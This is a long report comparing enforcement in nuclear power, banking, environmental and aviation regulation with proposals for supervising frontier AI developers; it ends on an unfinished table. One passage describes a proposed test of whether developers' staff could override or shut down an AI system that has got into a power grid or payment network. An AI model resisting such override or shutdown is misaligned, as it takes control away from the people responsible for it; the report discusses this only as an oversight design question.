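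One interview can't show whether the belief or the behaviour came first. In *The Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence*, Makkai and Braithwaite (1994) used data from inspections of 410 nursing homes between 1988 and 1990, and again found partial support for the effect of expecting detection. In Becker's formula, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the fine, but these executives seem to have reacted to the chance that an inspector would find a problem, even when they didn't expect much to happen afterwards.

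Concluding from the nursing home research that AI regulators could manage without penalties would be risky. Nursing home regulators had a narrow range of sanctions, and a home that leaves residents in wet beds has other reasons to fear being caught, such as angry families. If an AI developer ran a safety test a month late, few people outside the industry would notice.

### Whether firms notice a responsive regulator

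Christine Parker, who described the compliance trap, also studied Australia's competition regulator with Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen. Parker and Nielsen's *The Fels Effect* drew on a postal survey of 999 large businesses in 2004 and 2005. Nielsen and Parker's *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (2009) examined how firms perceived the regulator's behaviour during an investigation, including how it reacted to what they did.

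They looked for tit-for-tat, as in Scholz's game, and for a restorative approach, in which the regulator and the firm discuss the harm and agree how to repair it. They found little sign that the regulator used tit-for-tat. Where it did, they found a small amount of evidence that firms behaved better, but not that their attitudes improved. The restorative approach had a clearer effect on attitudes but none on behaviour.

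The study tested what firms noticed. An official may think she has been lenient by dropping one of five charges, while the firm may remember only the other four. An AI oversight body that wants its leniency to encourage cooperation would have to tell the developer what action it had decided not to take, and why.

The difference between attitudes and behaviour could also matter more in AI than in competition law. A cartel investigator can seize emails, so a firm's good opinion of her helps only a little, but an evaluator working inside an AI developer depends on engineers to volunteer information. If a restorative approach made those engineers more willing to talk, it could be valuable even if the company's conduct stayed the same. Nielsen and Parker didn't measure candour, so this effect is a guess.

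Rorie, Simpson and colleagues, in *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy*, asked business professionals how they would respond to invented situations whose details varied. Respondents' views on whether regulators were fair and legitimate affected their answers only when they had direct contact with those regulators. A reputation for fairness may therefore have little effect on managers who never meet an official. At an AI company, the safety team may well handle all contact with regulators, while the person who sets release dates has none.

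### What a fine teaches other firms

Punishing one firm can change how others behave, an effect called general deterrence. Scholz and Gray found that plants had fewer workplace accidents both when inspectors visited them and when similar plants faced more inspections. A 10% increase in inspections that led to penalties would reduce accidents by about 2%. The chance of a penalty and its size had different effects, a difference the simple deterrence formula does not account for.

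*Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (2005), by Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward, found a much larger effect on water pollution violations at American pulp and paper mills. In the year after a regulator fined one mill, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds. The effect on other mills was almost as strong as the effect on the fined mill, which suggests that managers watch how the regulator treats other mills and revise their view of the regulator. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect.

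Looking at the other mills reduces the selection problem, because their conduct didn't provoke the fine. It doesn't eliminate the problem, since a state might start fining mills while also tightening enforcement in other ways. If the result carries over to AI, a single serious fine could influence all the other frontier developers, and a lack of fines could have the opposite effect. In the North Carolina study, builders had a year to watch their regulators impose almost no fines.

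Publicity can also improve compliance. In 2009 the American workplace safety regulator began to issue press releases about firms with penalties above roughly $40,000. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson compared workplaces near firms just above this cutoff with workplaces near firms just below it. The firms on either side were probably much alike, so which of them got a press release was close to random. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at nearby workplaces in the same industry. Johnson estimated that the regulator would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

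This is some of the best evidence in the literature, and it is encouraging for bodies such as UK AISI and CAISI that can publish reports but can't impose fines. However, every press release announced a penalty, so Johnson's study doesn't show what a critical report achieves without a penalty. The employers also seem to have improved mainly because they feared a reaction from their own workers, who were the people in danger. Staff at an AI developer might object to a skipped safety test, but the people it endangers are mostly outside the company and may not hear about it.

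A body that examines models by consent would also find it harder to publish criticism, because a developer could respond by ending its agreement. The workplace regulator could embarrass a firm and still inspect it the next month. Australia's competition regulator didn't face that risk either when its then chair, Allan Fels, used the media aggressively against firms that broke the law. Parker and Nielsen report that opinion was sharply divided on whether his approach was effective or desirable.

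### When firms keep promises to police themselves

A developer's safety framework commits it to policing itself. The closest statistical evidence on self-policing comes from the Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, which, much as in Kaplow and Shavell's model, reduces penalties for firms that find, report and correct their own violations. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short studied whether firms that used the policy changed their behavior.

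*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) compared plants that had reported their own violations with similar plants that hadn't. The plants that reported went on to comply better and pollute less. Regulators also inspected them less afterwards, which the improvement seemed to justify. A plant that is about to improve anyway may be more likely to report its violations, so reporting may not have caused the change. Even if it didn't, regulators can still use self-reporting to help decide where to send inspectors.

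*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines which plants kept their promises to police themselves, using records from 1993 to 2003 on plants subject to the Clean Air Act. Plants were more likely to keep the promise if they and their competitors faced frequent inspections, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep it.

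These studies suggest that inspectors can visit self-reporting firms less often but shouldn't stop visiting them. An AI oversight body could easily make the mistake of no longer inspecting the developer that publishes the longest framework and reports the most incidents, because that developer seems to need checking least.

*Certainty of Punishment* cites Short and Toffel's work as evidence that explicit threats reduce compliance, which is awkward for deterrence theory. It argues that a small penalty can reduce a manager's willingness to obey the law by more than it deters him from breaking it, similar to what happened at the Israeli day-care centres. But selection may again affect this result, since regulators presumably threaten the plants they trust least, and those plants would be the most likely to break a promise. American developers made their 2023 commitments under political pressure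 but without a specific threat of penalties, which on Short and Toffel's evidence is fairly favourable to compliance. However, almost nobody was inspecting the developers regularly, which made compliance less likely.

### Why the studies of cooperation disagree

Comparisons of entire enforcement programmes tend to favour coercion, even though most studies of individual inspectors and plants favour cooperation. Earnhart and Glicksman describe several of these programme comparisons. Harrison (1995) found that Canadian pulp and paper mills, whose regulators mostly relied on cooperation, complied significantly less often than American ones. Burby (1995) compared state programmes against soil erosion and concluded that the best performers tended to be highly coercive. Andreen (2007) found that compliance with water pollution rules did not change while many American states were moving towards cooperation.

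Both groups of studies could be right. Friendly and stern inspectors in the same programme usually enforce the same law, so a firm that ignores a friendly inspector risks much the same penalty. Canada and the United States differ in their penalties as well as in their inspectors' manner. If so, friendliness works when firms know they could face harsher treatment, as Ayres and Braithwaite predicted. North Carolina fits this explanation less well because its friendly inspectors had so little enforcement power, and countries also differ in many other ways, including the age of their mills.

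Scholz (1991), in *Cooperative Regulatory Enforcement and the Politics of Administrative Effectiveness*, tested the combination more directly by comparing how American states enforced workplace safety rules. He found that cooperation made enforcement more effective at reducing injuries. He also found that the groups the rules were meant to protect opposed and sabotaged cooperation, because they found a flexible agency harder to control. That is a problem for tripartism, which would include such groups in negotiations. A campaign group that distrusts AI companies might treat every private agreement between a regulator and a company as a betrayal.

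Later research on wastewater contradicts Scholz. *Extent of Cooperative Enforcement* (Earnhart and Glicksman, 2015) found that cooperation increased self-audits where inspection and enforcement were relatively light, but seemed to reduce them where inspection and enforcement were strong. *Effect of Cooperative Enforcement Strategies on Wastewater Management* (Raff and Earnhart, 2018) found that more cooperation made severe enforcement less effective at improving how plants managed their wastewater. Perhaps plants with a friendly regulator didn't expect one tough measure to be followed by another.

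This conflict may come partly from the different measures used. Scholz counted injuries, which everyone wants to reduce. A plant that inspectors visit constantly may reasonably do fewer audits of its own because the inspectors are already finding its faults. In that case, fewer self-audits would not indicate worse compliance. An AI oversight body should be just as careful when interpreting the number of internal tests a developer runs.

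May and Winter's *Regulatory enforcement and compliance* (1999) examined how Danish local authorities enforced environmental rules on farms and found that the agencies' enforcement choices did more for compliance than individual inspectors' manner. Similarly, a friendly AI evaluator probably can't make up for an oversight body that examines the wrong models.

### Skilled inspectors and repeated contact

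Studies repeatedly found that inspectors' skill and familiarity with firms mattered, whichever enforcement style the study favoured. Experienced inspectors got better results in North Carolina. Chemical plants audited themselves more when their relationship with the regulator was stable. Disapproval worked in nursing homes only where the inspectors and managers had some connection. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), a review of 30 articles, found inconclusive evidence on whether responsive regulation works. It also found repeatedly that inspectors need training or written guidance to use the extra discretion this approach gives them.

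AI oversight bodies can easily maintain repeated contact with firms because they oversee so few. Recruiting skilled officials is harder, because the people who best understand frontier models can usually earn far more at the companies that build them. Long contact also increases the risk of capture. None of these studies measured whether the friendliest officials were overlooking violations, and surveys that rely on managers' answers would rate a captured regulator very highly.

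The AI industry has half a dozen frontier developers, too few for anyone to repeat this research. If Earnhart and Glicksman had surveyed six plants instead of 215, with all else equal, their confidence interval would have run from about 57% fewer self-audits to about 260% more. Counting each model release separately would give more data, but several releases from one company share managers and a regulator, so they add much less information than several companies would. Researchers could still learn something from a sudden change. For example, they could check whether other developers start running their tests on time in the months after one developer pays its first large fine.

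## Permanent inspectors in banking and nuclear power

Half a dozen AI developers are too few for much statistical analysis, but regulators in banking and nuclear power have long overseen small numbers of large, complicated firms. The United States has 54 nuclear power plants. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight most important bank holding companies. In both industries, officials spend years on a single firm, have wide access to its records and staff, and work for agencies that can issue binding orders. In two of the best-documented failures, inspectors had already seen signs of trouble at the firm.

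### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors permanently at power plants in the late 1970s. It has normally kept at least two at each site. They have an office there, walk around without an escort, sit in on the plant's daily meetings and read the reports in which staff record faults. Each inspector normally stays at a site for no more than seven years, so that they don't grow too close to the operator.

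A resident inspector can't close a plant on her own authority. She reports what she finds, and the agency grades each finding by colour under the Reactor Oversight Process, introduced in 2000. For faults that affect the reactor, the colour depends on how much the fault raises the yearly chance of core damage.

| Colour | Added yearly chance of core damage | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | The operator fixes the fault, and inspectors check a sample of such fixes |
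| White | Up to 1 in 100,000 | An extra inspection |
| Yellow | Up to 1 in 10,000 | A larger inspection of the causes |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | A broad inspection of the plant, with senior officials involved and orders possible |

This works like an enforcement pyramid whose steps the regulator has fixed in advance. An operator can dispute the colour but has less room to bargain over the consequences. The NRC also publishes the colours and most of its inspection reports.

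The scheme depends on calculations that nobody can yet do for AI. Nuclear engineers have detailed models of how a chain of failures could melt a core, so they can estimate how much a broken pump matters. An AI oversight body could still set its responses in advance, but it would have to define its grades in words, such as "test late", "test missing" and "test result false".

### How bank examiners grade and correct banks

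Bank examiners look for dangers that the rules miss. Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, gives an example from an early set of international rules on how much capital banks must hold against losses. The rules required capital only for credit lines longer than a year, so banks began offering many lines of just under a year. They obeyed the rule while taking more risk than its drafters had intended, and only someone inside the banks could see it happening. Similarly, if a law required tests for every "new model", an AI developer could avoid them by calling its next model an update.

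American examiners grade each bank on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity (whether it can raise enough cash to pay what it owes) and sensitivity to market risk. The grades run from 1 (best) to 5 and are confidential. A poor grade can block a merger and raise the price of deposit insurance. When examiners find a fault, they can send the bank a "matter requiring attention", a written demand for correction that itself carries no penalty. If the bank doesn't comply, they can lower its grade or seek a formal order.

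Under the 1863 law that created national banks, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) could punish a violation only by closing the bank, so it often did nothing. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, at first could only withdraw a bank's insurance. In 1966, Congress let the agencies issue formal orders to stop unsafe practices and remove executives, and it added fines in 1978. Ayres and Braithwaite's warning about regulators that can only revoke a licence therefore applies to roughly the first century of federal bank supervision.

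### What confidentiality buys and what it costs

A bank that tells its examiner about many doubtful property loans needs to know that depositors won't read about them the next morning and empty their accounts. Confidentiality also makes it easier for a risk manager to admit that she doesn't trust her own department's figures. An AI developer has similar reasons to want confidentiality. An attacker might learn something from its test results, and an engineer will speak more freely if his remarks won't be published.

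The drawback is that outsiders can't tell when examiners are too lenient. A bank that finds its examiners too strict can complain to their superiors or to a friendly member of Congress, as Tarullo points out, but nobody outside has the information to complain about lenient ones. People living beside a river may notice that pollution inspectors have become lax, but a flawed risk model can sit in a bank for years before a shock exposes it. Agency heads can also relax supervision without the public consultation they would need to change a rule, which Tarullo calls "stealth deregulation".

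The public usually learns what examiners did only after a bank fails. Since 1991, the inspector general of the responsible agency has had to investigate every failure that causes a material loss to the deposit insurance fund, with access to the confidential files.

Nuclear inspectors learn a good deal even though they publish most of their findings, so candour doesn't require total secrecy. An AI oversight body could publish which commitment a developer had broken and how long the fault had gone unfixed, while withholding test results and the names of people who spoke to inspectors. Outsiders could then at least see whether old faults were accumulating.

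### Davis-Besse and the postponed shutdown

Early in 2001, workers at a nuclear plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the lid of a reactor. If a tube breaks off, cooling water escapes. In August the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their tubes by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002.

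NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by 31 December. FirstEnergy offered to bring its shutdown forward to 16 February and take extra precautions until then, and the NRC accepted. In March, workers found that acid leaking from a cracked tube had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the reactor's high-pressure water at that spot.

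The hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse had been growing for years. Rust-coloured deposits had built up on the lid, and staff repeatedly had to replace air filters clogged with rust. NRC inspectors were on site every day and knew about some of these signs, but nobody recognised what the rust meant, and the agency still rated the plant a good performer. In 2002, the NRC's own task force concluded that the damage was preventable and that the agency had failed to put together information it already had.

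The NRC's cooperation with FirstEnergy turned into delay when the agency set the draft order aside. Asking the company to explain itself had been reasonable, since it might have had good evidence that its tubes were sound. By late November FirstEnergy still hadn't shown that they were. The new date was about halfway between the NRC's deadline and the date the company wanted, and was based more on bargaining than on engineering.

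The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision. He also found that the agency seemed to want absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, although it could close one whenever it lacked reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. The NRC's chairman disputed the report. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found in 2004 that the NRC had no specific guidance for deciding on a shutdown and had relied on a flawed estimate that understated the risk.

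The NRC was also negotiating on false information. In 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that employees had misled the agency about the reactor's condition while arguing for more time. The reactor ran with the hole for seven more weeks because of the extension, though the extra time didn't create it. An AI oversight body would be less exposed to such bargains if it announced beforehand what evidence would justify a late test and what would happen at the deadline if the developer didn't have it.

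### Silicon Valley Bank and the slow escalation

Silicon Valley Bank had quadrupled in size within a few years. Most of its depositors were technology companies, and 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry. The bank had put much of the money into long-dated bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. The rules let it leave most of those losses out of its reported capital, which therefore stayed well above the legal minimum.

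The Federal Reserve published a critical review of its own supervision of Silicon Valley Bank in April 2023, seven weeks after the bank failed. Examiners had identified some of the bank's problems, and it had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times as many as similar banks. In July 2022 the bank fell short of a new requirement to keep enough liquid assets to last 30 days. The examiners may have accepted its argument that the shortfall was merely "operational", and they took no action.

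The bank's own models also gave worrying results about its liquidity and interest rate exposure. It responded by changing the models' assumptions instead of its practices. Tarullo finds it hard to imagine a clearer warning sign. The bank had stopped correcting the problem, so cooperation only caused delay, and the examiners had good reason to stop writing requests and impose a binding plan. Instead, the Federal Reserve spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement, which it had not finished when the bank failed.

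On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on a bond sale. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected another $100 billion in withdrawals the day after. Regulators closed it on 10 March, two days after the announcement, so a timetable measured in months was too slow to help.

Tarullo can't tell from the official reports whether the local examiners were too patient or their superiors too slow to approve tougher action. The inspector general's report suggests that the Federal Reserve's leaders had made formal enforcement harder to start. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a 2026 paper by Mehta, uses banking before 2008 to make a similar point about frontier AI, that discovering a risk is different from acting on it.

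If a model crosses a danger threshold in an AI developer's safety framework, the developer can also raise the threshold or redesign the test. Sometimes that will be right, because early tests are crude. An oversight body could require the developer to act on the original result until outside evaluators accept the change.

### Evidence that close supervision reduces risk

Davis-Besse and Silicon Valley Bank are famous because they went wrong. Tarullo warns that such cases provide no information about the banks that examiners saved, and that hindsight makes decisions that were reasonable at the time look foolish.

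Broader studies are more encouraging. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) studied a regional supervisor of savings and loan associations that lost most of its examiners after moving from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983. The lenders it oversaw then took more risks than similar lenders elsewhere. The move had little to do with the lenders' behavior, so the comparison avoids much of the usual problem that examiners choose to visit troubled firms.

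The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get extra attention from supervisors, so a bank may get more attention than an equally big bank in another district. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) compared such banks and found that those that got more attention held less risky loans, with no lower growth or profits. Tarullo accepts that supervision has probably made banking safer on the whole. But he doubts that it is good enough at catching dangers in banks that comply with the rules, because three of the larger US banks failed within two months in 2023.

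### Nuclear operators that inspect each other

After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American nuclear operators set up their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, it sends a team that includes engineers from other companies to grade each plant. INPO keeps the grade from the public but tells the heads of the other companies, so an executive whose plant does badly has to face peers who know the grade. The industry's insurer also takes the grades into account.

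Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), explains why companies agreed to this. Another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country. Federal law also makes all reactor owners share the cost of a large accident. A careless operator therefore endangered the other owners' businesses, which gave them good reason to put pressure on it.

Peer pressure wasn't always enough. INPO criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's top executives left. INPO seems to have been much more persuasive once the regulator had shut the plant. INPO teams also visited Davis-Besse while the lid was corroding, and they didn't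 prevent the damage either.

Some people want a similar body for AI. A Lawfare article reported that the executive branch was considering an industry self-regulatory organisation, and described the usual model as having compulsory membership, industry funding and a government agency that can overrule the organisation. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) argues that such a body could play a narrow role but couldn't replace public oversight. INPO's history mostly supports this argument, since the NRC always regulated the operators as well.

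AI developers also compete more fiercely than nuclear operators did in the 1980s. Most of those operators were local monopolies, so one could teach another how to prevent leaks without losing customers. A frontier developer that explains how it fixed a dangerous fault may help a rival release its next model sooner. But a disaster caused by one company's model could bring restrictions on them all, so developers may have some of the same reasons to police each other that nuclear operators had.

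### How inspectors can end up on the firm's side

Regulatory capture can be material, when officials go easy on a firm in the hope of a well-paid job later, or cultural, when they come to see problems as the firm does. Permanent inspectors are especially exposed to cultural capture because they spend years in daily contact with the firm's confident, well-informed staff.

The evidence for material capture in banking is weaker than often assumed. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) studied the careers of American bank regulators and found that their moves into banking were more consistent with banks needing people who understood new or stricter requirements than with capture. Tarullo adds that banks have little use for a former examiner who missed problems. A strict examiner may therefore have better job prospects than a lenient one.

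Cultural capture is harder to measure. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had done so little before the financial crisis. He reported that they deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own bosses. In 2019 the GAO reviewed how the OCC supervised large banks and found that it had some policies against capture but could do more to reduce the risk. One of its concerns was whether examiners kept full enough records of how they reached decisions. Without such records, nobody can check later whether examiners dropped a criticism because the bank had a good answer or because it had complained.

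Tarullo thinks that examiners' incentives within their own agency may be a bigger problem than capture. The heads of an agency can't watch what every examiner does, so they issue priorities, which become a checklist. An examiner who works through the list is safe even if the bank later fails for a reason that wasn't on it. One who pursues her own concern has less time for the list, and her superiors may not support her. If the bank learns that they don't, it may start ignoring her. Supervisors have told Tarullo that a bank failure seems unlikely and distant, while the consequences of displeasing their bosses are immediate.

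A bank examiner may hesitate to pursue a problem that isn't on the list of required checks. From the outside, this would look much like regulatory capture, but banning job offers from banks wouldn't cure it. An AI evaluator with a list of 12 required tests could easily hesitate in the same way to spend a week on a strange behaviour that none of them covers.

Politicians also put pressure on supervisors, often where there is no regulatory capture. In 2006 the banking agencies proposed guidance to restrain risky lending on commercial property. Members of Congress from both parties complained that it would harm growth. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many after heavy losses on such loans. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect the heads of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal by the president. Tarullo expects the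 ruling to apply to the OCC and the FDIC, though perhaps not the Federal Reserve, and to make their leaders more responsive to a president who wants more lending now.

### Remedies for capture

The OCC lets a lead examiner stay at one bank for no more than five years, according to *AI Companies Need "Close Supervision"*, an Arabic-language article by Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes. Hughes suggests three years for AI because the technology changes so fast. Rotation brings in someone who hasn't already accepted the firm's excuses, but it also discards knowledge that took years to build. There is little direct evidence on whether rotation makes examiners stricter.

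The evidence for using two agencies is better. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many American banks on a fixed schedule, so the same bank faces both within a short time. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal examiners were about twice as likely as state ones to downgrade a bank. State examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources. The paper found little evidence that examiners' hopes of a bank job explained the gap. An AI oversight body might therefore gain more from a second opinion from an agency with different loyalties than from replacing an inspector with a colleague from the same office.

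A cooling-off period bars officials from working for a firm they oversaw for a set time after they leave the regulator. Senior American bank examiners generally have to wait a year. If material capture is as limited as the career studies suggest, a longer wait would achieve little in banking. It could do harm in AI, because many people who can examine a frontier model expect to return to a developer at some point, and some might refuse an inspector's job if they had to wait longer.

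In cross-firm examinations, supervisors review the same subject at several firms at once. These examinations became more common after the 2008 crisis, when critics complained that supervisors had studied each bank alone and missed risks the banks shared. They may also help against capture. If five AI developers have run a test on time, an evaluator will find it harder to accept the sixth's explanation that its computers were busy. There are so few developers that a single team could compare all of them.

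Outside reviewers can also check the supervisors. Inspectors general do this after a bank fails, when hindsight makes the supervisors' mistakes look obvious. Reviewers could instead check random files from firms that haven't failed, much as engineers in Gujarat repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings. Supervisors would then have a reason to follow up a fault even when a disaster seemed unlikely.

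### The Federal Reserve's changes to supervision

The Federal Reserve has recently lightened its supervision. In October 2025 it announced plans to cut its supervisory staff by about 30%, and it told examiners to focus on material financial risks. A staff memo described this as "a significant shift from past operating practices" (RegReport, *New sharpened focus for Fed examiners released*, 2025). The Federal Reserve also changed its ratings for large banks, so a bank can now count as well managed even if its governance and controls are rated deficient.

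Guynn and Williams revised the instructions in April in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026). Examiners now need specific approval for any cross-firm examination, according to Tarullo. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the new principles favour the banks on balance (*Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles*, 2026). The stated aims still include spotting serious threats as early as possible (Orrick, *Fed issues updated statement outlining supervisory principles*, 2026). The Federal Reserve replaced this version too, with a statement dated 24 September 2026.

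Michelle Bowman, who is in charge of supervision at the Federal Reserve, says it is sharpening its focus, not narrowing it. Material non-financial risks such as cybersecurity still count, according to Patomak's *Vice Chair Bowman Elaborates on Supervisory Priorities and Examination Approach*. Seru (2026), in *The Hidden Risks of Simplifying US Bank Supervision*, agrees that the old system needed modernising because it was decades old and weighed heavily on small banks, and because supervisors now have much better data. Even Tarullo, who calls the new focus badly misguided, accepts that examiners sometimes made too much of trivial faults or insisted on one "best practice" when a bank's own method worked.

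Seru's main objection is that judgement can't be reduced to financial figures. In his research, examiners' opinions of a bank's management helped predict later declines in its asset quality and earnings that often didn't show on its balance sheet. The opinions varied between examiners but were still informative. He would use AI tools to make examiners more consistent and leave decisions to people who can be held accountable for them.

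Both sides can cite the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. Its examiners focused on how it managed liquidity and paid too little attention to whether it could raise enough cash, which is close to Bowman's complaint. But its reported capital was comfortably above the minimum, and the examiners' problem was acting too slowly on faults they had found. A higher bar for criticising banks would probably have slowed them further.

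The new approach would work poorly for AI. A bank's losses eventually appear in its accounts, and examiners can measure its capital in the meantime. If an AI developer skips a test, the only sign may be a gap in its records. An evaluator who could act only on material harm could not respond to that gap until someone used the model in an attack.

### Proposals to supervise AI developers

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills argues that governments should oversee frontier developers much as they oversee banks. A law would forbid companies to train models with more than a certain amount of computing power unless they submitted to supervision. Officials would receive regular reports, and could demand further documents, sit in on meetings and interview staff. At first they might mainly spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious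 risks, they could delay a release, require changes or revoke a licence.

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer paper behind the proposal, Wills argues that governments should use supervision only where no other approach would work and where the goal outweighs the danger of giving officials so much discretion. He thinks frontier AI qualifies because fixed rules would soon be out of date and many of the worst risks are still speculative.

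Regulators also have reason to watch developers continuously instead of waiting for each release. A company may use a powerful new model internally for months before selling it, and firms can prepare more easily for a scheduled test than for an unexpected question. Continuous supervision is expensive, but half a dozen developers would need far fewer officials than the banks do. The officials wouldn't necessarily have to work at the company, since British bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices.

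Peter Conti-Brown, a historian of bank supervision, and Kevin Werbach made a related proposal in a *Wall Street Journal* commentary in May 2026. A hostile blog post, A Plebe's Site's *Experts Everywhere* (2026), appears to quote from it. In the quoted passages, industry fees would pay for an AI supervisor. The president could dismiss its leaders, but its expert staff would have some protection from day-to-day politics. This would fit the Supreme Court's recent ruling better than an agency with fully independent leaders.

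The blog's author objects that bank examiners missed obvious mistakes before the failures of 2023, and that the federal government can't keep secrets from Chinese spies. Wills also takes the security risk seriously, because every official with access to a model gives thieves another person to target. Supervisors could reduce this risk by examining the most sensitive material on the developer's premises and never taking copies away, though that wouldn't stop an official from passing on what she has learned.

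Wills also worries about mission creep, in which an agency created to prevent catastrophes takes on privacy, discrimination and other complaints until it neglects its original job. A narrow legal mandate would help, provided other regulators have the power to handle those complaints. He lists capture and arbitrary decisions among the other dangers, but considers none of them serious enough to justify rejecting the proposal.

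Banks may also be easier to supervise because they rely on government guarantees. Conti-Brown describes supervision as a way of managing a government's guarantees to its financial system. A bank that loses its deposit insurance can hardly stay in business. AI developers have no comparable guarantee to lose, so their supervisors would depend more on licensing powers or the power to block a release. The embedded evaluators that some developers have promised to admit would have neither of these powers unless a government granted them.

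The lack of agreed measures of safety may be the hardest problem. Bank examiners can refer to capital requirements, which roughly indicate how much risk the authorities will accept, and nuclear inspectors can refer to estimates of core damage. Where no such rule exists, as Tarullo says of some banks' liquidity, supervisors have to decide for themselves how much lost business to accept for more safety. An AI supervisor would face that choice at almost every release, and a developer that disagreed could reasonably question officials' authority to make it.

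Hughes suggests a test that wouldn't require a complete theory of AI safety. Each developer would have to show that its staff could override or shut down a system that had got into a power grid or a payment network, in a scenario they hadn't seen beforehand. He takes the idea from the stress tests in which large banks must show that they could survive a severe recession. However, the Federal Reserve announced in December 2024 that it would consult the public on its stress-test scenarios, which gives the banks an early look at the test.

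## Self-reporting and delegated inspection in aviation

Nuclear plants can have resident inspectors, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes and enforces American aviation safety rules, cannot put an inspector in every cockpit. It relies on other people to report problems. Pilots, mechanics and airlines report their own mistakes in return for lenient treatment, and aircraft makers' employees check many of their company's designs on the FAA's behalf. Both arrangements would appeal to an AI oversight body with few experts, but each has gone badly wrong at least once.

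### Why NASA holds the pilots' reports

On 1 December 1974, the crew of a TWA flight approaching Dulles airport in Virginia misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

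The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975 and soon decided that people would report more if another organisation received the reports. It chose NASA, which neither punishes pilots nor investigates accidents. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, mostly with the FAA's money.

Suppose a pilot descends to the wrong altitude because a chart confused her. She sends NASA a form with her name on a strip at the top. Two analysts read it within five working days, and one may phone her for details. If the chart could mislead others, NASA sends an alert without her name to whoever can correct the chart. NASA then returns the strip to her as a receipt, without keeping a copy, and eventually destroys the original report, according to its *ASRS Program Briefing*.

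The FAA is not allowed to ask NASA for her report or use it against her, but it might hear about the descent from a controller and find that she broke a rule. The receipt then saves her from a fine or suspension if she meets the conditions in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The mistake must have been inadvertent and must not raise doubts about her competence. She must have filed within 10 days, and the FAA must not have found her in violation during the previous five years. Accidents and crimes get no protection, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the names still on them.

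This is a better deal than the one in Kaplow and Shavell's model, where a firm that confesses is certain to pay a reduced penalty. The pilot faces no penalty and tells the enforcer nothing, so even a small chance that a controller noticed her makes the form worth filling in. That is probably one reason NASA gets so many reports. It received about 400 a month in the early days, 106,087 in 2023, and an average of 11,000 a month in 2025, according to AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip, Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025).

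In the late 1970s the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, complained that "blanket immunity" was stopping the agency from enforcing its rules. He proposed restricting it, but modified his proposal after pilots and others in aviation immediately objected.

### Reports from airline staff and from companies

Airlines and repair stations can also set up an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) for their own employees. More than 500 organisations participate, according to Air Facts Journal. A company manager, an FAA inspector and usually an employee representative review each report as a committee. Each member must find the outcome acceptable, even if it isn't the one they prefer. If the members can't agree about an apparent violation, the FAA inspector decides whether to accept the report.

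Once the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the employee, who may have to retrain instead. An employee who doesn't complete the retraining loses the protection. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) also bars the company from using the report to discipline anyone, with exceptions for crimes, drugs, alcohol and falsified records. The committee can recommend that the company change a procedure, but the company can refuse, and the programme's manager then records the reason.

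Since the early 1990s, the FAA has run a voluntary disclosure programme for violations by companies. The current version, set out in *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024), requires the company to stop the violation immediately and agree on a "comprehensive fix" with the FAA, followed by an audit to check that the fix worked. An inspector and a more senior manager must both approve the disclosure. If they reject it, the FAA can use everything in it as evidence.

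| | ASRS | Staff programme (ASAP) | Company disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
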